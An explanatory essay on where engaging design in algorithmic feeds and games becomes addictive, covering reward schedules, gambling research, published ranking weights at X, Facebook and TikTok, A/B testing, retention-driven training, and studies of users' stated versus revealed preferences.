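# Engaging versus addictive design in algorithmic feeds and games: where the line falls and who draws it

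## What separates an engaging product from an addictive one, and why it is hard to see

Algorithmic feeds and video games are products that their makers keep adjusting in response to what users do. A feed is the stream of posts or videos that an app such as TikTok, Instagram or YouTube shows each user, and it is algorithmic when software picks the items and their order. A product is engaging when it holds people's attention and they come back to it. Calling it addictive adds the claim that some of those people have trouble stopping, or wish they had stopped sooner. In everyday speech people use the two words interchangeably, and a reviewer may call a puzzle game addictive as praise. Regulators in Europe and courts in the United States now have to distinguish them more exactly.

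Engaging and addictive products are hard to tell apart because the same techniques can produce both. Autoplay, for example, can save a viewer a tap, but it can also lead to a night of lost sleep. In *Addictive Design and Digital Platforms*, Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) and competition commission (CNMC) accept that an engaging service is not a concern in itself. They become concerned when design choices undermine users' ability to decide for themselves, exploit particular vulnerabilities or obstruct the natural exits from a service. They list endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and algorithmic recommendations among the common examples, but add that none of these is necessarily unlawful on its own.

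### What companies measure, and why longer use pays

A recommender system is software that predicts how each user will respond to different items and uses those predictions to choose which items to show and in what order. It makes the predictions from log data, the service's record of each user's actions, such as what they opened, how long they watched and where they stopped. The company uses the same data to compute its engagement metrics, which count what users do, such as minutes watched, likes, sessions per day or money spent. Retention is the share of users who come back after a set time. If 1,000 people install a game on Monday and 400 of them open it on Tuesday, its one-day retention is 40 percent.

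Companies find out whether a change raises these numbers by running A/B tests, which give random groups of users different versions of a product and compare their behaviour. In a hypothetical test, version A of a video app waits for a tap before playing the next video, and version B plays it automatically after three seconds. After a month, users of version A watch an average of 47 minutes a day and users of version B watch 52. Retention is also a little higher with B, so the company gives B to everyone.

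Because the test assigned users at random, the company can conclude that autoplay caused the five-minute increase. But an average gain of five minutes could come from everyone watching five minutes more, or from one user in twelve watching an extra hour while the rest watch as much as before. The company can check which happened, since its logs record each person's minutes, but those minutes cannot show whether the people who watched an extra hour were glad they did.

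Companies have a financial reason to prefer version B. Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist, told the Senate Commerce Committee in 2019 that advertising ties a platform's profit to how much attention it captures. Harris is a prominent critic of the industry, but the arithmetic behind his claim is simple. Suppose a feed shows one advertisement every two minutes and advertisers pay $6 per thousand showings. Someone who watches for half an hour a day then brings in about $33 a year, compared with about $197 for someone who watches for three hours.

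Free-to-play games earn their money by selling things inside the game, so each extra day of play is another chance to sell. One such product is the loot box, a purchase with random contents ("gacha" is the Japanese form). A game with a flat monthly subscription earns nothing extra from a player's thirtieth hour in a week, though its maker still needs the player to renew.

### From Skinner's laboratory to *Hooked*

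The worry about such products predates them. In the mid-twentieth century, the American psychologist B. F. Skinner put hungry rats and pigeons in a chamber where pressing a lever or pecking a disc delivered food. Some animals got food after a fixed number of responses, others after a number that varied unpredictably around an average. Animals on the unpredictable schedule responded more for each reward and kept going longer after the food stopped. In an essay collected in *Cumulative Record*, Skinner called this schedule "the heart of all gambling devices and systems". A reward whose timing or size a person cannot predict is called a variable reward.

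Skinner made a point in *About Behaviorism* that later writers often leave out. The same pattern of reward acts on people who prospect, invent, do research or compose music, but observers usually credit their behavior to "dedication rather than compulsion or irrationality". If he is right, a variable reward does not by itself show that a product is addictive. *The Dynamics of Rewards and Punishments in Video Games*, a pilot study, offers limited support for this. Its players enjoyed a game that rewarded them only some of the time significantly more than games that rewarded them every time.

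The darker possibility is best documented in commercial gambling. *Addiction by Design* (2012), by the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll, draws on fifteen years of field research in Las Vegas among gamblers and the people who build the machines. One gambler, a hotel worker the book calls Mollie, spent whole paychecks in two-day sessions of video poker and cashed in a life insurance policy to keep playing. Mollie played to stay in what Mollie called the "machine zone", where nothing else matters, rather than to win a jackpot. At an industry panel, Schüll heard manufacturers describe the same thing as "time-on-device". A player at a modern machine can finish a game every three or four seconds, with no dealer to wait for. In *Understanding gambling addiction*, Schüll told MIT News about another gambler who was irritated by winning, because the credits took time to count up and broke the flow.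 That does not fit easily with the simple explanation that unpredictable wins keep people playing.

The gambling industry has favoured the view that the trouble lies in the gambler rather than the machine. This view is supported by the finding that only 1 to 2 percent of the general population meet the criteria for pathological gambling at any time, with another 3 to 4 percent in a milder category. But Schüll reports that many critics find general population figures misleading, because problems are a good deal more common among people who gamble. Among regular gamblers the share reaches 20 percent by some estimates, and studies attribute between 30 and 60 percent of gambling revenue to problem gamblers. Schüll also cites research in which regular players of video gambling devices became addicted in about one year, compared with three and a half years for other gamblers. Part of that gap could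 reflect who is drawn to machines, since people choose which games to play. But it appeared even in people who had regularly gambled in other ways without trouble, which is hard to explain by temperament alone. Schüll sides with researchers who treat addiction as a relationship that develops through repeated contact between a person and a thing, so that the properties of both matter.

In 1993, as gambling machines were taking over the casino floor, B. J. Fogg, then a graduate student in psychology at Stanford University, coined the word "captology" for the study of computers as persuasive technology (MIT Technology Review, 2010). The examples in Fogg's *Persuasive Computers* (1998) were mostly wholesome, such as a heart-rate monitor that sounds an alarm when the wearer's pulse leaves a chosen range and a CD-ROM character who praises children for eating vegetables. Fogg made intent central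 to the definition. Because machines have no intentions, a computer counts as persuasive only if the people who make, distribute or adopt it intend to change someone's attitudes or behaviour, including their own, as when a dieter buys a calorie counter.

Game designers were also reading psychology. In 2001, John Hopson, later head of user research at the studio Bungie, published an article on applying reward schedules to games. By the time he returned to the subject in *10 Years of Behavioral Game Design with Bungie's Research Boss* (Game Developer, 2012), critics were complaining that such methods put players in a "Skinner box". Yet the once radical idea that handing out rewards affects how people play had become, in Hopson's words, "simply a given".

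The handbook of the movement appeared in 2014. Nir Eyal and Ryan Hoover, in *Hooked*, describe a cycle of four steps:

1. A trigger, such as a notification or a pang of boredom, prompts the user.
2. The user takes a simple action, such as opening the app.
3. A variable reward follows.
4. The user puts something in, such as a saved picture, a stated preference or an invitation to a friend, which makes the next round more attractive.

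With enough repetitions the user forms a habit, a response triggered by a familiar cue with little deliberation. Companies want this because users with a habit return without costly advertising. In the book's running example, a woman clicks on one holiday photograph and ends up scrolling for forty-five minutes. Eyal and Hoover intend the method to help people do what they already want to do, and warn that irresponsible use can turn bad habits into "mindless, zombielike addictions for some users". But a designer cannot tell from their four steps whether a product is helping its users or addicting them.

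Some of the designers later became critics. In November 2017, Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, said that its builders had asked how to "consume as much of your time and conscious attention as possible" and had knowingly exploited a weakness in human psychology (Axios, 2017). Aza Raskin, who designed infinite scroll in 2006, told the BBC that companies were sprinkling "behavioral cocaine" over their interfaces, in remarks that BGR reprinted in *Insiders Say They Designed Social Media To Be 'Behavioral Cocaine'*. Infinite scroll removes stopping points, which are moments, such as the end of a page or a game level, that prompt a person to decide whether to go on. Harris, who had studied at Fogg's Stanford laboratory, made both complaints to the Senate, saying that products draw people in with rewards like those of a slot machine and give them no cue to leave.

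These statements come from insiders, so they are good evidence of what companies were trying to do but weaker evidence of what happened to users. Emily Dinsmore (2018) made this objection to the BBC programme in *The myth of social-media addiction*, arguing that it is hardly surprising that a social-media company wants people online for longer, and that it remains a question whether the products are actually addictive.

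### Three users

Three invented people will serve as test cases. All are adults.

Ines watches short videos for three hours a day, mostly after midnight, and regrets it nearly every morning. Callum plays an online role-playing game with a group of friends for thirty hours a week, pays a $15 monthly subscription, and does not regret it. Ruth plays a puzzle game for twenty minutes a day and spends $400 a month on its random draws. We leave open whether she can afford this or minds it.

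| | Time per week | Spending per month | Own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 21 hours | nothing | regrets it |
| Callum | 30 hours | $15 | no regrets |
| Ruth | 2 hours 20 minutes | $400 | open |

Ranking the three by minutes of use would make Callum, the only one who is content, the greatest concern and Ruth, who spends about $40 per hour of play, the least. A two-hour daily cap would cut into Callum's evenings with friends and never interrupt Ruth. Ranking by money moves Ruth to the top but puts Ines, who pays nothing and is unhappy, at the bottom. Time of day would pick out Ines, but also every nurse who watches videos to wind down after a late shift. Each measure reflects something real about one of the three but misjudges someone else.

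### Design, state and harm

Arguments about addictive products tend to treat three questions as one: what the design does, what state the user is in, and whether harm follows.

Investigators can study a product's design without meeting any users. They can look for missing stopping points, variable rewards and obstacles to leaving, and use A/B tests to measure how much longer people stay because of them. Some of these features may be dark patterns, which are interfaces that deceive or manipulate users into choices they would not otherwise make. But infinite scroll doesn't deceive anyone in any obvious way, and Ruth may have read the odds before buying a draw.

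Several competing terms describe use that a person struggles to control or that conflicts with their wishes. Compulsive use is use that a person finds hard to control and continues even though it conflicts with their aims. Problematic use is researchers' broader term for loss of control that comes with trouble in daily life, without a diagnosis. Gaming disorder is the World Health Organization's diagnosis for the severe end in games. Economists speak of a self-control problem, the gap between what a person does in the moment and what they would choose in advance. A habit alone is none of these, since someone may check the weather forecast twenty times a day without thinking and be no worse for it.

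Harm means lost sleep, debt, failed exams or neglected children. It often comes with loss of control, but either can occur alone. Callum could lose a job over the game and still calmly judge that it was worth it. Ruth could choose every purchase deliberately and still run up a debt because she misjudged the odds. Harm that accompanies a product may also have another cause. If Ines had insomnia before she installed the app, the videos may be filling hours when she would have been awake anyway.

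Calling a product "designed to be addictive" makes a claim about the product and a claim about the person using it, and usually one about the designers' intent. Under Fogg's definition, an investigator would look for what the makers intended. But Schüll told MIT News that no machine designer was asking how to addict people; they talked about raising profits. A/B testing makes it easy to harm users without meaning to. If the extra minutes from autoplay come largely from people like Ines, the company will adopt the version that is worse for them, perhaps without anyone knowing.

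Definitions of addictive design differ in which of these elements they include. *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* (Osborne Clarke, 2025) summarises a 2025 European Commission consultation that described it as features "that make consumers spend more time and money online than intended". This definition depends on the user's own intention, so Ines's three hours a night are a concern but Callum's thirty hours are not. The AEPD and CNMC also consider the designer's purpose. They describe features meant to make people use a service for longer, more often or more intensively than they might choose under less persuasive conditions. Even Callum's game could qualify under that wording if its makers built it to prolong his evening sessions and he would otherwise have played for twenty hours, even if he is just as happy with thirty.

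## How a feed's ranking formula is tuned for engagement

Autoplay is a single setting that a company can test once and leave alone, but the order of a feed depends on dozens of numbers that engineers can adjust separately. Each adjustment changes what people see next. X, formerly Twitter, has published its ranking code and, since August 2026, many of these numbers, so its feed is a good example.

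### From millions of posts to one screen

X builds a new "For You" feed for each request. The notes X (2026) released with its code in May describe the steps. Antipov (2026) gives the numbers in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian-language article on the August release.

1. The software gathers candidates. One component fetches recent posts from accounts the user follows. Another searches the rest of X by turning the user's history and every post into lists of numbers and picking the posts that match the user best.
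2. Filters remove duplicates, posts more than 48 hours old, posts the user has already seen and anything from blocked accounts.
3. A model predicts how likely this user is to take each of more than a dozen actions on each remaining post. The actions include liking, replying, watching a video, lingering and following the author, but also muting, blocking and reporting.
4. The software multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results.
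5. Further rules adjust the scores, and the posts that come out highest go to the user's screen.

The fourth step is the ranking formula:

score = sum of (weight of an action × predicted probability of that action)

X's August weights are 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 5 for a reply. Suppose the software is ranking two posts, one showing a carpenter repairing a chair and one saying that people who buy handmade furniture are fools. In the invented predictions below, the user is more likely to like the first and more likely to reply to the second.

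| Action | Weight | Chair repair | Furniture insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% → 0.050 | 4% → 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.5% → 0.025 | 2% → 0.100 |
| Repost | 1 | 1% → 0.010 | 1% → 0.010 |
| Score | | 0.085 | 0.130 |

The insult ranks first because of the replies it would probably provoke. If X cut the weight of a reply from 5 to 1 and changed nothing else, the chair would rank first, with a score of 0.065 to the insult's 0.050. The order flips at a weight of 2. The user's tastes and the model's predictions are the same in both cases.

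Weights can also be negative. X gives −43.2 to a tap on "not interested", −58.8 to muting the author and −234 to a report. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of past actions. People who divided 234 by 0.5 after the release and said that one report cancels 468 likes were therefore mistaken. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, could lead readers to the same mistake by describing a reply as worth around five points per action. Reports are on average more than a thousand times less likely than likes, so X needs a large weight for them to affect the score at all. In the example, a one-in-5,000 chance that the user reports the insult lowers its score by 0.047, just enough to put the chair on top.

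Later rules can reverse that order. X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75. If the user follows the author of the insult but not the carpenter, the chair post drops back to second place. Other rules lower the scores of repeated posts by one author, move similar posts apart and lift some new posts by little-known accounts to around fifteenth place. According to Antipov, X knowingly accepts a slightly lower calculated score to add variety.

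### What the platforms have chosen to count

In 2012 YouTube switched from ranking videos to get the most clicks to ranking them on a combination of clicks and watch time. A click reflects only the appeal of the title and picture, while watch time also reflects the video itself. Clicks fell at first but retention rose in the long run, according to the company's own account. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a write-up of a workshop with people from seven large platforms, cites that account. By 2019 YouTube was also using predictions of how viewers would answer satisfaction surveys in its ranking.

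Facebook changed its formula because engagement was falling. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN Business story based on internal documents, dates the plan to December 2017 and the launch to early 2018. According to KVIA's copy of the story, the new metric, "meaningful social interactions", gave 1 point for a like, 5 for a reaction emoji or a reshare without text, 15 for answering an event invitation and 30 for a substantial comment, message or reshare. Facebook could then scale the total by how close the two people were, multiplying it by 0.3 if they were strangers.

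These weights were based partly on what people said they wanted. KEYT reports that Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Reaction emoji had already counted five times as much as likes since 2017, according to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*. Facebook reasoned that picking an emoji signalled a "greater emotional impression" (quoted in Nieman Lab, 2021). But all five emoji earned the same, so an angry face promoted a post as much as a heart did. By 2019 an internal report had found that the new metric was pushing up articles on divisive topics such as abortion, religion and guns. People may value comments from their friends without valuing the posts that draw the most comments. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts.

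TikTok's scoring became public through a leak in December 2021. Smith, in *How TikTok reads your mind*, a New York Times column, described an internal document that named four goals: "user value", "long-term user value", "creator value" and "platform value". It contained this equation:

Plike × Vlike + Pcomment × Vcomment + Eplaytime × Vplaytime + Pplay × Vplay

*What Makes TikTok Tick* interprets P as a predicted probability, E as an estimated amount and V as the value TikTok puts on each kind of behaviour. According to the leaked document, as quoted by We Got This Covered, the real equation is much more complicated but follows the same logic. The playtime term matters most for someone like Ines, who may never like or comment on a video. Her watch time is enough to rank her next video. The leak is five years old, though, so it is better evidence of the method than of TikTok's current weights.

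Twitter first published weights in March 2023, and readers disagreed about them. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* cited one interpretation that a reply was worth 27 retweets. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* gives a reply a weight of 13.5, which makes it worth 27 likes. helloai's *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model* recalls that reporting a post carried a weight of roughly −369. X published a rebuilt system in January 2026, but heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* noted that the code did not make clear how the system evaluates content. The August release gave the working weights.

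The table sets a like at 1 in each system and uses the second reading for 2023.

| Action | Facebook, early 2018 | Twitter, March 2023 | X, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Repost without comment | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Reply or comment | 30 if substantial | 27 | 10 |
| Copied link | – | – | 40 |
| Report | – | about −740 | −468 |

X now gives a reply much less weight, relative to a like, than Twitter did in 2023. Outsiders can't easily tell how much that changed the feed, because the effect also depends on how often each model predicts a reply.

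### What language models have changed

The older systems made their predictions from many separate variables. Facebook's used more than 10,000, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, and Twitter's 2023 ranker used hundreds that engineers had designed by hand. X now uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, adapted from its Grok-1 language model. Just as a chatbot's model predicts the next word from the words before it, X's ranker predicts a user's next action from a record of what that user has liked, replied to and shared. X says it has removed every hand-designed variable and most of its rules of thumb.

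The predictions have changed, but the formula is still a weighted sum with weights that people choose. The 0.75 multiplier and the boost for little-known accounts are also hand-made rules. Better predictions make a feed more effective at finding whatever its weights reward. If replies carry a high weight, a model that predicts replies more accurately will find more posts like the furniture insult.

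A feed can also use a language model to rank posts by their content rather than by users' behaviour. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports an experiment in which a language model rated how strongly each post expressed particular values, and participants chose which values their feed should promote. The order of posts in the resulting feeds did not correlate with their order in the platform's engagement-ranked feeds.

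### Choosing the weights by experiment

A company can run an A/B test to decide how much weight its ranking formula should give a reply. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a test before launch usually runs for one or two weeks, and a team may also compare its changes over six to twelve months with a group of users who never received them. Short tests are good at detecting changes in clicks and time spent, but they can't show whether people will still be using the product a year later.

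The workshop reached no consensus on how to choose the weights that maximise long-term retention. Trying every combination would take too many large, slow experiments. Analysing old log data takes fewer resources, but people who reply a lot differ from people who don't in ways that statistical methods cannot fully correct for. Participants agreed that, as a rule of thumb, actions that take more time or effort, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, tend to matter more for retention than quick taps.

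Two cases show how much the length of a test matters. Facebook gave a random group of users a formula with fewer quality terms, which mainly meant weaker penalties for clickbait and pages full of advertisements. After one month, these users were seeing about 0.4 percent more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. YouTube made roughly the opposite change, lowering the scores of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5 percent after three weeks, but by three months it was higher than in the comparison group. A two-week test would probably have favoured the lower-quality content in both cases.

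### Training a feed to bring people back

None of the actions on X's published list is "opens the app tomorrow". Engineers can train a recommender system to aim at return visits directly by using reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries out choices and adjusts them according to the rewards that follow. The software chooses what to show and might receive, say, one point for each day on which the user comes back. Training then raises the expected value of

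r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is today's reward, r₂ is tomorrow's and so on. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later days count. When γ is 0 only today matters. When it is close to 1, the software may accept fewer visits now in return for more later. The practical difficulty is that a user may see hundreds of posts before each return visit, and nothing in the log data marks which of them made the difference.

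A system that optimizes for visits further ahead may also change what people like. In an invented example, a user who enjoys gardening videos opens the app on 50 days out of 100, and a user who enjoys political quarrels opens it on 70. If the feed shows the gardener quarrels instead, visits fall to 40 percent of days for the first two weeks, then rise to 70 percent because the gardener has come to enjoy them. Over 100 days, quarrels bring about 66 visits, compared with 50 for gardening videos. Software that optimizes for the next day's visits will therefore keep showing gardening videos, but software that optimizes over 100 days will do better by changing the user's taste. This can happen without any engineer intending it, and it would count as a success in the retention figures.

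The argument assumes that feeds can change people's tastes and that training can find ways to do so. There is good evidence for the first. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 4,965 active X users in the United States to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. The algorithmic feed led people to use X more, adopt more conservative policy priorities and follow more conservative activists, according to Nature Asia (2026). Switching the algorithm off for people who already had it had little effect on their views or on which accounts they followed. One likely reason is that accounts people followed because of the algorithm still appear in a chronological feed.

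The study provides little evidence about the second assumption. Twitter's published 2023 formula scored each post by the actions it was likely to prompt, with no term for the user's future tastes, so the political shift could have been a side effect. Training that rewards return visits would also reward shifts in taste that bring users back, but the data may be too noisy for the training to detect them. Ordinary A/B tests could produce the same result more slowly, because a company that keeps whichever weights retain the most users will also keep weights that retain them by changing what they like.

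A feed can change a person's taste without making it worse. Someone who discovers jazz through a feed, for example, may be grateful. Asking the gardener afterwards only gets the opinion of someone who now enjoys quarrels, but relying on what people wanted beforehand would have ruled out the jazz.

### Adding surveys and quality scores

Companies also put signals into the formula that do not come from engagement. A quality score rates the post itself, regardless of who sees it, for example by how likely it is to be clickbait. Companies also ask a small random sample of users questions like "Is this post worth your time?" and use a model to predict how everyone else would answer. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe were using such surveys. The predictions are rough. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 with people's real answers,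 so the predictions account for about 4 percent of the variation.

Even rough predictions of users' survey answers can change what a feed shows. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook began using predictions of whether people would call a post "worth your time" to help rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12 percent. It also built a model to predict which posts people would dislike, based partly on taps on the small X in a post's corner. Using this model in the ranking cut "viral inflammatory content" by 8 to 10 percent and improved "worth your time" ratings by 3.3 percent. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models was associated with higher long-term retention, but the authors, some of whom work at the platforms, know of no clear public evidence for this.

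Effects on people's lives as a whole are much harder to find. When Facebook tested its "meaningful social interactions" ranking in 2018, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5 percent. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between those who had the new ranking and those who had gone without recent changes for six months. As in the autoplay example, the effect on a few people could be larger than these averages suggest.

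Surveys about single posts would also miss what bothers Ines. If her videos last thirty seconds each, she sees about 360 of them in three hours. She might sincerely answer that each one was worth the time and still regret the night. A formula that predicted her survey answers perfectly would show her better videos, but it only ranks them, and infinite scroll would keep delivering them.

User settings have had little effect by themselves, because on most platforms only a few percent of people change them. A 2021 Meta document reported that 0.72 percent of people chose to hide like counts when they had to turn the option on. When Meta hid the counts by default, 35 percent left them hidden.

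### Engagement as evidence of what people value

Companies reply to their critics that engagement is evidence of value, because people watch, share and return to what they like. X says it uses people's past engagement to work out what is relevant to them. Facebook spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the goal of meaningful social interactions was "to improve people's experience", in remarks that Canal Meio reprinted. The argument has some force, because behaviour covers every user, whereas surveys reach few and small changes in wording can alter the answers. People also spend more time on feeds ranked by engagement than on chronological ones.

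*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people want what such a feed selects. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person, and also gathered the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then saw the tweets in random order and reported what emotions each one expressed, what emotions it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

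Overall, people preferred the algorithm's tweets to the chronological ones by 0.06 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much the answers typically vary, and researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small.) For political tweets, they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18. The algorithm's political tweets also expressed much more anger, by 0.75. Participants rated them as more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, both by 0.24, and felt worse about that side after reading them, by 0.17. The researchers had expected the algorithm to leave readers less angry, sad and anxious, because they thought pleasant feelings bring people back. This was the only one of their five main hypotheses that the data did not support.

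These results give the companies' argument a little support. Ranking by engagement was very slightly better than date order at picking tweets that people wanted, but it did worse on politics. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and ten tweets at one moment cannot show what a feed does over months.

Milli and colleagues also re-sorted each person's twenty or so tweets by what that person had said they wanted. The new feeds were happier and less partisan, but mostly because they contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Ranking by what people say they want therefore has its own problems, although this test was limited because the researchers had few tweets to choose from and the algorithm had picked about half of them.

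Some kinds of engagement are probably better evidence than others. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed the fact that the 2023 formula apparently did not predict whether a user would pause on a tweet while scrolling. It argued that ranking by pauses would promote trash that people "can't help rubbernecking". Twitter did, however, count staying on a tweet for two minutes or more. The list of predictions that X published in 2026 includes "dwell".

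In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 X users on 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism, and compared each person's "For You" feed with posts from accounts that person followed. The algorithm was more likely to boost posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that fitted them, because users engaged more with what they disagreed with. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) also says that feeds drift further from what people care about as algorithms get better at reading behaviour, but the study's comparison of two feeds cannot show a trend.

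A post that clashes with a voter's values may still be welcome, since the voter may be glad to know what the other party is saying. Still, people do seem to distinguish engaging posts from welcome ones. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) clearly separated the news that tends to draw engagement from the news they thought a feed should put first. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg described a similar gap, writing that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking Facebook's rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

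## Unpredictable rewards, and whether feeds really use them

Feeds often predict wrongly what people will like, so a user cannot tell before swiping whether the next video will be good. Many critics believe this uncertainty keeps people swiping, and they compare feeds to slot machines. *Internet Addiction*, a 2012 overview of research and treatment, claims that the whole internet "functions on a variable ratio reinforcement schedule". That term has an exact meaning, so researchers can check whether the description fits.

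### Four schedules of reward

A reinforcement schedule is the rule that links responses to rewards. Ratio schedules depend on how many times an animal or person responds, and interval schedules depend on how much time has passed.

| Schedule | When the reward comes | How laboratory animals typically respond |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | After a set number of responses, such as every tenth | Quickly, but with a pause after each reward |
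| Variable ratio | After a number of responses that varies around an average | Quickly and steadily, with little pausing |
| Fixed interval | For the first response after a set time, such as five minutes | Slowly after a reward, then faster as the time approaches |
| Variable interval | For the first response after a time that varies around an average | Steadily, but more slowly than on a variable ratio |

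Animals respond faster on ratio schedules because each extra response brings the next reward closer, while extra responses on an interval schedule gain almost nothing. Swiping through videos resembles a ratio schedule, since each swipe brings another chance of a good one. Checking a post for new likes is more like an interval schedule, because the likes arrive when other people give them, no matter how often the user checks.

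Schedules also affect persistence, which psychologists measure by stopping the rewards, a procedure called extinction, and counting how many more times the animal responds. Skinner's animals kept going longer after unpredictable rewards, perhaps because they were used to long runs without food.

People are harder to study this way, since they count, guess at rules and follow instructions. An explainer on Medical Xpress cites research that found more of this persistence in frequent gamblers, though persistent people may simply be more likely to gamble. *The Fun and Function of Uncertainty* (Shen, Hsee and Talloen, 2018) provides better evidence, from four experiments with real incentives. People repeated an action more when the incentive was uncertain than when it was certain, even if the certain one was worth more money. This happened only once they had begun repeating the action, and only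 if they learned the outcome immediately. Shen and colleagues conclude that finding out is itself rewarding. Someone swiping through a feed meets both conditions, but the experiments tested incentives such as discounts, not videos.

### An average of ten swipes

Suppose each swipe gives Ines a 10 percent chance of a video she loves, regardless of what came before. Psychologists call this a random ratio schedule, a close relative of the variable ratio schedule, and slot machines work the same way.

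Ines waits an average of 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 swipes for a video she loves, but few of her waits are close to ten. The chance of n swipes without one is 0.9ⁿ, so about 27 percent of her waits end within three swipes, just over half end within seven, and 12 percent last more than twenty. In a night of 360 videos, she can expect to love about 36 and to have about four waits of more than twenty swipes.

If an app places good videos at random, with a one-in-ten chance each time, a viewer who has just seen twenty disappointing videos will still wait ten swipes on average for the next good one. Her average wait never gets longer. If the app instead made every tenth video a good one, she would know after each good video that nine poor ones were coming, and that would be a natural time to leave.

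### Dopamine and surprise

Learning theorists describe the effect of surprise with a quantity called the reward prediction error:

prediction error = reward received − reward predicted

After each try, the learner adjusts the prediction by a fraction of the error. If a video that Ines loves is worth 10 points and any other is worth 0, she will eventually predict 1 point per swipe. A loved video then produces an error of +9, and any other an error of −1. These errors average out to zero, but every swipe still produces an error. If every video were worth 1 point, the errors would disappear.

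Dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to signal to one another, is relevant here because of recordings from monkeys, reviewed in *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates*. Dopamine neurons fire more when a reward is better than predicted and less when it is worse. According to *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, they do not respond to a reward that the animal fully predicted.

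Dopamine matters more for wanting a reward than for liking it, as Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?* Wanting shows in how much effort a person or animal will make to get the reward, while liking depends mostly on the brain's own opioids and cannabinoids. This doesn't fit the popular idea that dopamine is pleasure, or Sean Parker's remark that Facebook's builders wanted to give users "a little dopamine hit" when someone liked their post, quoted in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*. Pleasure doesn't require a prediction error either, since people can enjoy a favourite song even when they know every note. Nor does prediction error fully explain what dopamine does. *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* (Diederen and Fletcher, 2020) describes theories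 in which dopamine also tracks how surprising an event is, whether it is good or bad.

An all-or-nothing reward is most unpredictable when the chance of getting it is 50 percent, not when it is rare. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* measures uncertainty by the variance, which for such a reward is the chance of getting it multiplied by the chance of not getting it. The variance is 0.25 when the chance is 50 percent and 0.09 when it is either 10 or 90 percent. The Centre for Gambling Research at the University of British Columbia cites a 2003 experiment in which the dopamine response was also greatest at 50 percent.

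### Likes and the timing of posts

The best-known test of these ideas on real platforms concerns people who post. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, analysed more than a million posts by 4,168 people. About half used Instagram, and the rest belonged to forums on men's fashion, women's fashion or gardening. The researchers treated each post as a press of a lever and the likes as food, then tested whether likes could explain how long each person waited before posting again.

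In their model, a person learns from this prediction error:

prediction error = likes received − C/τ − R × τ

Here τ is the time between posts, C is how much effort posting takes that person, and R is the person's running average of net reward. The second term penalises posting in a hurry. The third penalises waiting, since someone who usually gets many likes misses out on more by waiting. So the model predicts people will post sooner when they have been getting many likes.

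On Instagram, the wait between posts was about 18 percent (roughly eight hours) shorter when a person's recent rate of reward was high. On the three forums, it was 8 to 18 percent shorter. The learning model fitted about 70 percent of the Instagram users better than a model in which each person posts at a steady pace regardless of likes. To test whether likes were the cause, the researchers had 176 people share memes for 25 minutes and controlled how many likes they received. Participants waited about 11 percent longer between posts when each post earned 0 to 9 likes than when it earned 10 to 19.

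This is good evidence that likes affect posting, but it offers little evidence about unpredictability. In the experiment, likes varied randomly over an equally wide range in both conditions, and only the average differed. The model's main prediction is the same for ratio and interval schedules, so a good fit cannot show which one Instagram resembles. The Instagram users had all entered a photography contest in 2014, and the analysis covered only people with at least ten posts, so it would have excluded Ines, who watches and never posts. Lindström and colleagues say that their data do not directly show whether heavy use is addictive.

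Later studies have extended the method. *Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback* (da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar model to 16,613 Instagram users and found that adolescents were more sensitive to likes than adults. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models on the posts of 2,696 Twitter users. The best models combined learning from likes with habit, and they beat the 2021 model. People posted slightly sooner after getting more likes than expected, but those who posted most often showed more signs of habit. The study found no link between either tendency and well-being, though it may have been too small to detect one.

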